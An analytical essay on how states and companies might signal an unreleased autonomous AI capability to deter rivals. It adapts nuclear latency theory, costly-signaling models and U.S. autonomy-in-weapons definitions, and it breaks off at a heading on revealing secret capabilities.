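# Signaling an autonomous AI capability without deploying it

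## What a latent capability is and what a rival must believe about it

A state or company has a latent capability when it could produce and deploy a system within a known, short time but has not deployed it. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where the political scientist Matt Fuhrmann uses "nuclear latency" to describe a country that has the technology to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Similarly, a government or developer may have an AI system that can carry out long tasks on its own, but keep it off the market and out of military service because the system is unsafe, its use would be unlawful, or its release would start a race. It may still want rivals to know what it could do, because a rival that expects a strong response to a hostile move has a reason not to make one.

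A latent capability is hard for rivals to verify. Outsiders can watch a deployed system at work, but they see little of one that sits unused on its owner's computers, and a state or company with no such system gains by pretending to have one. Rivals act on what they believe, which may differ from the truth. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) discuss this gap several times in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers on the competition to build AI that equals people at most tasks. One contributor, Karl Mueller, grants that a disarming first strike with the help of AI may not be technically possible, but fear that a rival is about to manage one could still lead a government to attack first.

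### Definitions and three hard cases

An autonomous system is an AI system that takes many actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. An example is an agent that works overnight to find and repair faults in a company's network after a single instruction. A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next is not autonomous in this sense.

Military usage is narrower. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reserves the term for a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into computer networks, even though the agent is autonomous in the broad sense. The definition is unsettled even for weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions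 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies observe that the existing test concerns the human role in targeting, not what the weapon is made of. They want to extend it to the software that picks targets and directs whole groups of drones.

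Fielding means putting a system into operational use. The U.S. Department of Defense contrasts it with "testing, exercises, or experiments", and the same distinction applies to companies if operational use includes selling the system as well as using it against rivals. The holder is the state or company that has, or claims to have, the latent capability. Testing a system or having the holder's own researchers use it does not count as fielding. Breakout time is the time between the decision to deploy and a working deployment. For a capability to be latent, the breakout time must be short, and the holder must know it at least roughly. A laboratory whose staff think they could build a system in three years, or perhaps ten, has a research program rather than a latent capability.

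These definitions are harder to apply when a developer uses a system only internally. Suppose a developer has trained an agent that writes and tests software, and only the developer's own researchers use it. The developer has not fielded the agent, and if it could open the agent to customers in a few weeks, it has a latent capability. Internal use can already hurt competitors, since a developer whose researchers work faster will probably build its next model sooner. But a better laboratory has the same effect, and if that sort of advantage counted as fielding, almost nothing would be latent, because developers try their models out before releasing them. It is more useful to count a system as fielded once it starts to act on the outside world on the holder's behalf. A developer that let the same agent trade on financial markets or probe a competitor's network would have fielded it, even if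 no customer ever used it.

A model that a developer shares with selected partners can be both fielded and latent, depending on how the partners use it. Outside firms that look for faults in the model are testing it. But if a bank among them uses the model to search the software that the bank runs every day, the model is in operational use at that bank. It remains latent for the wider market and for any purpose that the partners' contracts rule out. A developer that calls such a model simply "unreleased" overstates its own restraint.

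The hardest case is a weapon whose human approval step can be switched off in software, such as a drone that finds and ranks targets by itself but fires only when an operator agrees. With the step on, the drone fits the U.S. Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. Because the step can be switched off, the drone also fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon *can* do. The department treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, apart from listed exceptions such as the defense of bases against saturation attacks.

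For signaling, it makes sense to say that the army has fielded the drone but that the drone's autonomous mode is latent. The breakout time may be close to zero. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) wrote that conversion to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". But breakout ends with a *working* deployment, which may still be months away if nobody has tested the autonomous mode against an enemy who jams and deceives it.

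Rules on human control do not remove this kind of latency. A draft defense bill that a U.S. Senate committee finished in June 2026 would require that operators can supervise such weapons, interrupt them and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Pentagon policy has used without a clear definition. A weapon could meet the bill's requirements and still have an autonomous mode ready to be switched on.

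### The five beliefs

Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists three general requirements for deterrence. The defender must be able to deny the attacker its gains or impose costs on it. There must be some chance that the defender would carry out the threat. The attacker must also believe that it will escape those costs if it leaves things as they are, a condition that Fuhrmann thinks scholars often fail to state. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implied assurance "And if you stop I won't."

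For a holder that has deployed nothing, ability is itself a compound. The parts have to exist, the holder has to put them to work before the outcome is settled, and the rival must not be able to prevent it. That gives five beliefs which the holder has to create in the rival's mind:

1. The components exist: a trained model, the computers to run it, people who know how, and for a weapon the machines that the model would control.
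2. The holder can deploy them in time.
3. They would survive an attempt to stop them.
4. The holder would use them if provoked.
5. The holder would not use them otherwise.

The existence of the components is the easiest of these to show, but it is harder to show for AI than for nuclear weapons. At a discussion reported by Lawfare, Joe Burton of the New Zealand Institute for Security and Crime Science said that everyone in the Cold War knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, whereas an AI capability that nobody can demonstrate will not deter much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a rival who sees a large data center learns something about capacity but little about purpose. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds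 that the models are opaque even to their makers, and that the incentive to keep a capability secret makes it hard to display as a threat.

A holder can partly demonstrate its speed by rehearsing a deployment and letting others time it, although a rehearsal only proves how fast the holder was on a day and under conditions it chose. Whether that speed is enough depends on how quickly the rival can achieve its aim. Fuhrmann gives the example of a country five years from a bomb that faces an enemy able to conquer it in four. The threat of a nuclear response is then empty, even if the country is certain to have the bomb in five years. If an AI holder has a breakout time of two weeks, its threat is just as empty against a cyberattack that does its damage over a weekend, though two weeks might be plenty against a naval blockade.

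Proving that a latent capability would survive an attack is awkward because the proof can help the attacker. A rival can use the delay before the capability becomes a real one to impose sanctions, offer aid or destroy the facilities. Mueller's remedies are to harden the infrastructure, conceal it and make it resilient. A holder can show a rival thick walls, but it can't show a hidden data center without exposing it. The best it can do may be to convince the rival that copies of the model exist in several places without disclosing where.

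Using the capability under provocation is a future choice, which no inspection or test can show. The holder can only threaten to use it and try to make the threat hard to abandon. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) compares two classic ways of doing so. A defender can burn money, spending conspicuously to prove that the stakes matter to it, or it can create audience costs, the damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for backing down after a public commitment. Large enough audience costs effectively bind the defender to fight. But in the paper's model, a greater capacity to create audience costs can leave the defender worse off. The paper proposes that the defender commit beforehand to how it will burn money, by law, prepared plans or an automated algorithm, while remaining free to fight or back down.

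The owner also promises restraint if it is not provoked, and the drone with the switch shows how weak the evidence for that promise can be. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be physically the same and differ only in their control software. Armed forces would regard an inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could upload a different version the next day. Altmann concludes that confirming in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously is "virtually impossible". He hopes instead that checks afterwards can establish whether a person controlled each attack.

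Strengthening one promise can also weaken the other. Lonergan notes that handing decisions to AI may make a threat more credible but can destroy reassurance if the rival doubts that anyone could call off the response. Similarly, a very short breakout time answers the doubt about speed but leaves the rival less warning if the holder's restraint turns out to be false.

The beliefs that make up a threat must all be true, so modest doubts about each one compound. A rival that gives each of the first four beliefs an 80 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, gives only a 41 percent chance that all four are true.

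### Cheap talk and costly signals

Announcing a capability gives a rival no reason to believe that it exists, because an actor without the capability would say the same words. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* attributes the problem to private information, which the sender has but cannot credibly share, and this failure can lead to outcomes as bad as war.

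A costly signal is an action that a party lacking the capability or the intention would find too expensive to copy. A model with two types of holder shows how it works. One type is able, meaning that it has the components and can deploy them, and the other is unable. The rival cannot tell which it faces. Either type gains the same benefit if the rival takes it to be able, and either can perform some action, say a demanding task in front of outside judges, at a cost that depends on its type. The action separates the types when

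cost to the able < benefit of belief < cost to the unable.

In this model, a holder that performs the task gains 10, but loses 2 if it is able and 14 if it is unable. (All the numbers here and in the example that follows are illustrative.) An able holder therefore comes out 8 ahead, while an unable one would end up 4 behind and so doesn't perform the task. The rival can work this out too, and concludes that whoever performs the task is able.

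Now suppose someone finds a way to fake the task for 6, perhaps because human operators can secretly do the difficult parts or the judges let the holder choose the problems. The able type still gains 8 from being believed, but the unable type now gains 4, so every holder would perform if the rival went on believing what it saw. The rival knows this, so it learns nothing from the performance and keeps whatever belief it had before.

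High cost alone would not have made the signal work. If the task cost 9 for both types, both would still perform it, and if it cost 11, neither would. A very costly gesture can therefore be worthless as evidence of ability, and a low-cost one can be excellent if its cost is low only for those who have the ability. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "costly" in a different sense, for statements or actions whose sender will bear a political, reputational or monetary cost for failing to make good on a threat or promise. It sorts such signals into four kinds according to when and how the sender bears that cost. This definition fits the two promises among the five beliefs, because there the rival doubts the holder's future conduct. For existence and speed, the rival doubts facts, so the relevant cost is that of faking them now.

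### From belief to deterrence

A signal may change a rival's beliefs without changing its behavior. Whether the rival acts differently depends on how far its beliefs shift and on what it stands to gain.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the holder is able. The holder then passes a test that able holders pass 90 percent of the time and unable ones pass 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 such holders, 27 of the 30 able ones would pass, as would 14 of the 70 unable ones. Since 27 of the 41 passes come from able holders, the rival should now put the chance at 27/41, or about 0.66.

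The rival is considering an act of aggression that would bring it a gain of 20. If the holder responds by deploying its system, the rival loses 100. An able holder responds with probability 0.6, and an unable one cannot respond at all. The loss would also come late, because the holder has to deploy first, and people count late losses for less. Fuhrmann illustrates the habit with a bill of $100, which most of us would rather pay in a week than today, and with a bank robber who is sure of prison but only after five free years. Let the discount for delay be 0.8. The expected loss is then

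chance that the holder is able × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100,

or 48 times the rival's belief.

| | Belief that the holder is able | Expected loss | Gain from aggression | The rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.30 | 14.4 | 20 | Attack |
| After a pass | 0.66 | 31.6 | 20 | Hold back |
| After a failure | 0.05 | 2.4 | 20 | Attack |

The threat deters the rival only after the signal. The break-even belief is 20/48, about 0.42, so the holder does not need to convince the rival completely. A failed public test nearly eliminates the rival's initial belief, which is a good reason for a holder with an unreliable system to avoid such tests.

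The result holds even if the test is easier to cheat or a response is less likely. The share of unable holders who pass would have to rise from 20 percent to 54 percent before a pass stopped deterring. A pass would also still deter if the chance of a response were 0.4 instead of 0.6.

Other assumptions matter more. One is that the holder's system survives. If the rival sees a better than 37 percent chance of stopping the deployment by sabotage or attack, the expected loss drops below 20 and aggression becomes worthwhile again. A longer breakout time also lowers the expected loss. Suppose each three months of delay multiplies the loss by 0.8. With a breakout time of nine months, the expected loss is 20.2, just enough to deter the rival. At a year it is 16.2, and the rival attacks.

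The example also assumes that a rival who holds back is safe. If the rival suspects that an able holder may deploy its system against it anyway, holding back also has an expected loss, and the threat depends on how much larger the expected loss from attacking is. Once the rival puts the chance of unprovoked use above about 0.22, that difference is less than 20 and the threat stops working, although the rival's belief in the capability has not changed. Better proof of ability helps only up to a point, because it raises both expected losses. If the chance of unprovoked use is 0.25, raising the rival's belief from 0.66 to 0.9 makes the threat work again. If the chance is above 0.35, even a rival who is certain that the holder is able will attack.

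With this rival and a fake that costs 6, a signal can fail to separate the types and still carry some information. Suppose all able holders perform the task and 60 percent of unable ones bluff. Of 100 holders, 30 able and 42 unable ones then perform, so a performance raises the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.42, the level at which it is indifferent between attacking and holding back. If the rival then holds back 60 percent of the time, a bluffer gains 6 on average, which equals the cost of the fake, so it has no reason to bluff more or less often. This outcome is stable, but many bluffs succeed and some able holders suffer an attack that a better signal would have prevented.

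### Why a company's audience is different

A state that signals a latent capability usually wants to deter a particular adversary from a particular kind of act. When a company makes the same claim, competitors, customers and regulators all hear it, and the company wants something different from each. It may hope that competitors will give up a product or hold off a price war, and that customers will wait for its system instead of signing with someone else. It mostly wants regulators to leave it alone. The company would ordinarily respond to a provocation by launching a product, which it has commercial reasons to do anyway, so competitors have little reason to believe that holding back will spare them.

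In the two-type model, suppose customers' belief is worth another 5 to the company, on top of the 10 it gains from competitors. The benefit is now 15 and the cost of faking is still 14, so a signal that was reliable between states is now worth faking. Regulators can instead discourage signaling. If being seen as able brings restrictions that cost the company 9, an able company that signals only to competitors gains 10 but loses 2 on the signal and 9 to the restrictions, so it does better to keep quiet. A company's silence is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the capability.

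Much of the AI capability that states might want to signal belongs to companies. Lonergan expects any deterrence strategy that involves AI to depend on private firms whose interests may differ from their governments', and CSET warns that commercial actors may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. A rival who hears a government threaten to use a company's model has to predict both whether the government would order the deployment and whether the company would comply.

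## Evidence from nuclear latency

The longest record of latent capabilities comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons. Sverre Lodgaard of the Norwegian Institute for International Affairs summarizes the count in Fuhrmann's 2024 book on the subject. Since the 1940s, 33 countries have developed the technology to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing), the two ways of making the explosive material for a bomb. Thirteen produced only laboratory quantities, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and the other ten built nuclear weapons.

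In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* begins with this statement. Kukoč added that other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace, because the start of production "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". His threat therefore included the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. But the capability behind it was weak. Yugoslavia had reactors, but its small reprocessing plant near Belgrade could separate plutonium only on a laboratory scale. An attacker who knew this had good reason to expect the war to end before Yugoslavia had a bomb.

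### Three ways to deter without a weapon

Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, uses the term "deterrence by proliferation" for a country's threat to acquire nuclear weapons but not to use them. Acquiring them can itself punish a rival, because a nuclear-armed country is more dangerous to attack and may take more risks. In 1961, Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, promised to get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel built them anyway, but Egypt never carried out the threat. Countries also make this threat to their protectors. Fuhrmann gives the example of Spain, which in 1973 showed the American secretary of state a study of how quickly it could build a bomb, in effect asking for more protection.

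In deterrence by delayed attack, a country threatens to build at least one bomb after a war has started and then use it. Japan is Fuhrmann's main example. Its nuclear plants are open to international inspectors, and no credible analyst thinks it has a bomb. But the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could make a crude one within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. China or North Korea might therefore treat Japan with some of the caution they would show a nuclear power. The threat can still work despite the delay, because countries usually consider nuclear weapons only when a war is going badly. In Vietnam, for example, the United States first seriously tried to invoke them about four years after its combat troops arrived.

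Japanese officials seem to believe in this strategy. A former defense minister said that Japan's nuclear latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions", and Joe Biden, as vice president, told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". These remarks suggest that Japan and the United States want the signal to work, but they are not evidence that China has ever held back because of it.

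Deterrence by doubt works on a rival who suspects that the country may already have a bomb.

A threat to acquire nuclear weapons is fairly easy to believe, but carrying it out would harm the rival less than a nuclear attack would. The threat also has no force unless the rival thinks the country would stay unarmed if the rival complied. A threat of nuclear attack is hard to believe, but it is terrible even if the attack is unlikely, and few countries fear a nuclear strike they did nothing to provoke.

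### Obstacles and conditions

Fuhrmann identifies three obstacles to latent deterrence: delayed punishment, the high cost of breakout and the risk of instability. Delay gives the rival time to interfere and lets it discount the punishment, as in the earlier example. It also means that deterrence depends on the rival's foresight. A leader who thinks of a country as "nonnuclear" may never consider that it could become nuclear halfway through a war. Michael Quinlan, a former British defense official, thought it imprudent to count on such "long-sighted" wisdom across the world.

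Discounting matters much more for a threat to acquire weapons than for a threat to use them. A nuclear strike is still a catastrophe if it comes in 18 months, but a leader whose aggression prompts a neighbor to arm itself may be out of office by the time the bomb is ready, or may have found someone else to blame.

Breakout is also expensive for the country that threatens it, which gives rivals a reason to dismiss the threat. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A smaller arsenal costs far less, but a country that builds one may face sanctions and lose allies, and it can carry out the threat only once. Finally, the signal may provoke what it was supposed to prevent, since a rival that expects a bomb may attack before the bomb exists or build its own.

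Fuhrmann sets three conditions for success despite these obstacles. The country must have enrichment or reprocessing technology that its rivals know about, the stakes must be high, and, for deterrence by proliferation, it must show restraint. Restraint also makes the other strategies safer, though it weakens deterrence by doubt.

Enrichment and reprocessing matter because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Countries have taken about six years on average to show they could make it and ten to make significant quantities. Of 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded. A country with working plants has therefore already spent most of the time a bomb requires, which leaves its rivals less time to stop it. By then, the plants also tend to be numerous and scattered. Brazil's nine sensitive sites and its reactors are spread across four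 states, so destroying three of the sites would achieve little.

High stakes make breakout worthwhile despite its drawbacks. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody could have expected Japan to build a bomb in response. But in 1982, U.S. National Security Council staff predicted that a humiliating defeat in the Falklands would make an Argentine nuclear capability "virtually guaranteed".

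Fuhrmann calls a nuclear program unrestrained when a country's leaders have decided to build a weapon, give the project high priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to turn back. A restrained country may still consider building one. It can show that it has gone no further by joining the Nonproliferation Treaty, admitting inspectors and avoiding work that only a weapon would need, such as preparing a test site.

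Even for a country that satisfies all three conditions, deterrence by proliferation works only if the target of the threat does not want nuclear weapons to spread. Donald Trump has at times endorsed a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann concludes that if this became American policy, Japan's threat to build one would no longer give it any leverage over the United States.

### Argentina, Belgium and the value of an active program

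In the early 1980s, Argentina and Belgium were about equally close to a nuclear bomb. Fuhrmann thinks Belgium could plausibly have built one first if both had tried. But other governments worried about Argentina, and he finds no indication that anyone dealing with Belgium considered the possibility of a Belgian bomb. He argues that they reacted differently because Argentina had an active enrichment program. Belgium had run a reprocessing plant from 1966 but shut it down in 1974.

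An active program sends a stronger signal than an idle capability, partly because it is expensive and can damage relations with other countries. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador in Seoul wanted to make clear that the whole security relationship with the United States was at risk. A government that doesn't care about keeping the nuclear option open is unlikely to spend that money or take that risk. Rivals can also easily forget an idle capability, while an active program draws their attention and makes them consider what it could lead to.

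The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries also differed in their security. Belgium was a NATO member with friendly neighbors, while Argentina went to war with Britain in 1982. Foreign governments may have worried about Argentina because it had stronger reasons to want a bomb. Belgium's own history is better evidence because it compares the same country at two different times. In 1958, when Belgium was moving toward reprocessing, the CIA predicted "strong pressures" for a Belgian bomb if France and West Germany got one. By the 1980s the plant had closed and the worry had gone, although Belgium still had the scientific expertise. The closure may not fully explain the change, because West Germany had stayed nonnuclear.

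### What the statistics show

Two early statistical studies reached opposite conclusions. In 2015 Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 and asked whether one started a militarized dispute with the other, ranging from threats and shows of force to war. They counted a country without nuclear weapons as latent if it operated at least one enrichment or reprocessing facility, even a laboratory. With other factors held at their averages, latency was associated with a nearly 40 percent lower chance of becoming a target. The result held after they accounted for which countries were pursuing a bomb. They called the evidence preliminary and warned that the relationship might not be causal.

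*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" and concluded that latency alone offers few security benefits. Latent countries in the data were no less likely than others to be the target of a violent dispute, and they were more likely to start disputes and to face American sanctions.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Latency might discourage threats and border incidents without affecting the rarer disputes in which people are shot at. Both studies also averaged across countries with very different aims. If latency helps countries like Japan but hurts those racing to build a bomb, the average depends on how many of each the sample contains.

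Fuhrmann changed the design for his book. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024), the chapter with the main tests, examines fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of U.S. troops after a country becomes latent. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024), a talk about the book, explains the test of foreign policy preferences. Fuhrmann used United Nations votes to measure how closely the policies of paired rivals agreed between 1946 and 2010. He then compared the change in agreement after one rival became latent with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for constant differences between the pairs, such as a border dispute that lasted throughout the period.

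The results depend heavily on restraint:

| Outcome after a country becomes latent | Restrained program | Unrestrained program |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a rival's foreign policy | Rises 8 to 12 percent, for at least six years | Falls 10 to 32 percent |
| International crises | Fewer | Much less reliable deterrence |
| Preventive attack | Less incentive for rivals | Significant risk |
| Rivals' own weapons programs | Less likely | Arms racing |

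Restrained countries that were allies of the United States also received more American troops after a delay.

These figures show how the earlier studies could have gone wrong. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 10 percent and a loss of 21 percent. If two-thirds of the programs in a sample were restrained, the two effects would roughly cancel out, and a researcher who ignored restraint would conclude that latency has no effect. However, the figures concern votes at the United Nations, and a rival that votes more like its neighbor may still plan to attack it. Fuhrmann does not include fewer fatal disputes among the benefits he lists in his talk or his 2025 article. He may have left them out of a short summary, but they are the outcome closest to the one for which Mehta and Whitlark found no effect.

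The measure of restraint is also weak. Fuhrmann coded what the latent country was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed it was doing, and he admits that officials within a single government often disagree about that. He therefore came to regard the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. The direction of causation is also unclear, because countries race for a bomb when they feel threatened. Some of the unrestrained programs probably began when relations with a rival were already getting worse, and difference-in-differences doesn't correct for that trend.

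### Preventive attacks and arms races

Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on another's nuclear plants, including plans that nobody carried out. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes actual attacks as relatively rare. They tend to come before the plants are operating, because bombing a working reactor could spread radiation. A latent power is therefore in the most danger while it is building the capability, when it attracts attention but cannot yet deter anyone.

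Iran is a recent test. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged the country well placed technically, since it could enrich uranium on a large scale, but handicapped by the belief of some American and Israeli officials that it was determined to build a bomb. In June, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The bombing fits Fuhrmann's argument that latency without visible restraint invites attack, but it fits equally well with Mehta and Whitlark's simpler claim that latency invites coercion.

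Restraint matters even more for arms races. A country cannot credibly threaten a nuclear attack on a rival merely for building a weapon. It can only credibly threaten to build one too, and that won't deter a rival that expects it to do so anyway. Fuhrmann finds that latent countries with restrained programs lower the risk that their rivals arm, while unrestrained programs encourage them to. Pakistan, for example, became more determined to get a bomb once it believed that India had brought nuclear weapons to South Asia. But restraint cannot help when the rival fears another country more. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test in 2006 to make South Korea want a bomb, but it tested anyway because its main fear was the United States.

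Fuhrmann has not changed his conditions since the book. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, August 2026) again names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed. All three can make fissile material, and few if any foreign observers think they are racing to build a bomb. Other American allies are further behind. In 2025, Fuhrmann described South Korea, which has worked with the technology for making fissile material only on a laboratory scale, as less well placed, and Poland's prospects as bleak because it has no such technology.

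### How close to a bomb is best?

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies countries that used the threat of a bomb to extract concessions from Washington, and finds a "sweet spot" between too little nuclear latency and too much. A country too far from a bomb cannot credibly threaten to build one, while a country too close cannot credibly promise to stop. Others assume that the second country will arm whatever they offer, so they have little reason to make concessions.

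Fuhrmann accepts the problem but argues that being closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, as long as the country can reassure its rivals. The disagreement is partly about what the country wants. In Volpe's cases, the country asks for something new and offers restraint in return, so the bargain depends on its promise. A country that only wants others to leave it alone asks for less and can also threaten a delayed attack, which may deter even a rival that expects it to arm. For a country that wants concessions, Volpe's advice to stop short seems right.

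An older debate is about whether latency could replace nuclear weapons altogether. Jonathan Schell, an advocate of disarmament, proposed in 1984 that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Any aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate, so deterrence would survive, and there would be no finished weapons to launch by accident or miscalculation. Schell compared this to chess players who have learned to see a few more moves ahead and end the game earlier.

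The international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz thought that the arrangement would collapse in a crisis because each country would hurry to rearm, fearing what another might do with "its moment of superiority". The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Their argument depends on the advantage of moving first. Schell's chess players can't race for that advantage because they take turns, but countries can. If the country that rearms first can bomb its rivals' plants or dictate terms to them, waiting is dangerous for everyone, even if all of them would prefer a world without weapons.

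History can't settle this dispute because every latent power since 1945 has existed alongside at least one nuclear-armed country. Japan, for instance, has had an American security guarantee as well as its own nuclear plants. Fuhrmann's data can show that latency has some value when some countries have nuclear weapons, but not that it would keep the peace if none did.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

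Fuhrmann developed his theory for nuclear programs. When the moderator of his 2024 talk asked about AI, Fuhrmann discussed whether it might weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He did not treat AI itself as a latent capability. The comparison below is therefore an inference from his nuclear work, not one of his findings.

His categories apply fairly well to autonomous AI. A threat to field an autonomous system resembles deterrence by proliferation when the system's use alone would hurt the rival, as when a company loses customers to a better product. It resembles a delayed attack when the holder would use the system against the rival, for example to break into its networks. The conditions for success are harder to transfer because they depend on physical and political facts about nuclear weapons.

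A country that wants a bomb must first make fissile material in specialized plants. Inspectors can find these plants, but they miss some. Of the 31 countries in the data from 2015, 21 had built at least one plant in secret. Still, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has found the hardest part of a bomb program.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a data center, but as Vaynman and Volpe pointed out, seeing one reveals little about what it is for. The lesson of Argentina and Belgium may still apply, since a developer that runs an autonomous system every day for its own research has a more convincing capability than one that only employs people who could build it. But this activity takes place on private computers, so the developer would have to find a way to let rivals see it.

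A latent nuclear power can build a bomb quickly, and a rival that starts from nothing needs many years to catch up. The holder of an AI capability may be able to act even faster. If it has already trained and tested a system, it might deploy it in days or weeks, which would largely remove the problem of delayed punishment. But its lead may be short if a competitor has similar computers and researchers.

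AI capabilities also become obsolete faster than nuclear weapons. A bomb of the type that destroyed Hiroshima would still destroy a city today, but an AI agent that could break into most networks last year may fail against this year's defenses. The holder of an AI capability therefore has to keep renewing its signal, whereas a nuclear signal can remain valid for decades. The holder also can't assume that a rival will fear a delayed response as much as an immediate one. That assumption is reasonable for a nuclear strike because the damage is so extreme, but few uses of AI would cause comparable damage.

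A short lead and a fast breakout together make Waltz's objection more serious for AI than it has been for nuclear latency. Two latent AI rivals could each be able to deploy within weeks and believe that the first to deploy would gain a lasting advantage. In a crisis, each would have a reason to deploy before the other. If the advantage of moving first is small, Schell's argument is stronger.

Building nuclear weapons violates a strong international norm, and often a treaty, which makes a country's threat to build them less believable and its promise not to build them more believable. A country can also support that promise by signing the Nonproliferation Treaty and admitting inspectors. AI has no comparable treaty, and companies have commercial reasons to deploy anyway, so a threat to deploy an AI capability is easy to believe but a promise to hold it back is not. Fuhrmann's results suggest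 that countries gain from latency when others believe they will show restraint, and provoke arms races when others do not.

A holder could try to create such costs for itself, perhaps through a law or contract that penalizes early deployment. Deterrence by proliferation also works only if the rival doesn't want the holder to deploy. A competitor that plans to sell a similar system may not care much whether the holder deploys first.

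**Ease of copying.** Most latent nuclear powers had foreign help with at least one plant, but nuclear technology spreads slowly because a country that obtains the designs for a centrifuge must still build thousands of them and make them work. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief gets the finished product and needs only enough computing power to use it. Spare copies also make a model harder to destroy than an enrichment plant, although the holder still needs computers to run it. A rival that sees the signal might therefore try to steal the model, which could give it the same capability as the holder, whereas bombing a nuclear plant delays the owner without giving the attacker a bomb.

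The danger of releasing radiation has helped to protect working nuclear plants from attack. Bombing an AI holder's data center would not release radiation, so a rival might hesitate less to sabotage it.

**Reversing a deployment.** Countries that get nuclear weapons rarely give them up. South Africa is the only one to have dismantled bombs it built itself. Fuhrmann counts this permanence among the drawbacks of breakout because it makes the decision so serious that rivals may doubt a country would build weapons over anything less than a vital interest.

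Whether an AI deployment is permanent depends on how the holder does it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can give customers access and later cut them off. This lets it make smaller threats, carry them out in stages, and offer to withdraw the system if the rival backs down. Such threats are easier to believe but also milder, because the rival may hope to negotiate the system away. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies, and the decision is as final as a nuclear test. Even a developer that can shut down an autonomous system can't undo what the system did while it was running, such as stealing a database.

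## Demonstrations

A developer that runs an autonomous system only on its own computers can still show outsiders something the system did. This is usually good evidence that the system can do it once, but much weaker evidence that it can do it reliably, because the audience may not have seen the failures. It also does not show how many copies the developer could run, how soon it could deploy them, or how well they would perform against an opponent.

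### Autonomous flight

In December 2022 the U.S. Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, with AI software at the controls. In September 2023 the software flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024. It reported that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A had not needed to take over, but it did not reveal who won.

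Rivals therefore learned that software could fly a real fighter close to another one without an accident. They did not learn whether it fought well, because the opposing pilot was a colleague following safety rules. Since the X-62A is a one-off research aircraft, the dogfights also gave little idea of how long the United States would need to field a fleet.

Later tests gave better evidence about breakout time. Two uncrewed jets, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In February 2026 the Air Force reported tests of other companies' mission software on these prototypes. A rival can now see that at least two manufacturers have suitable aircraft, so the breakout time is probably shorter than it was in 2023. The tests reveal much less about how the aircraft would perform in combat.

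A flight without a crew can also look more autonomous than it is. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when the United States should reveal its weapons, mentions that the U.S. Navy had converted EA-18 Growler jets into drones and controlled two of them from a crewed Growler. The Navy had shown that it could fly the jets without a crew aboard, but people were still controlling them.

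### When states reveal secret capabilities

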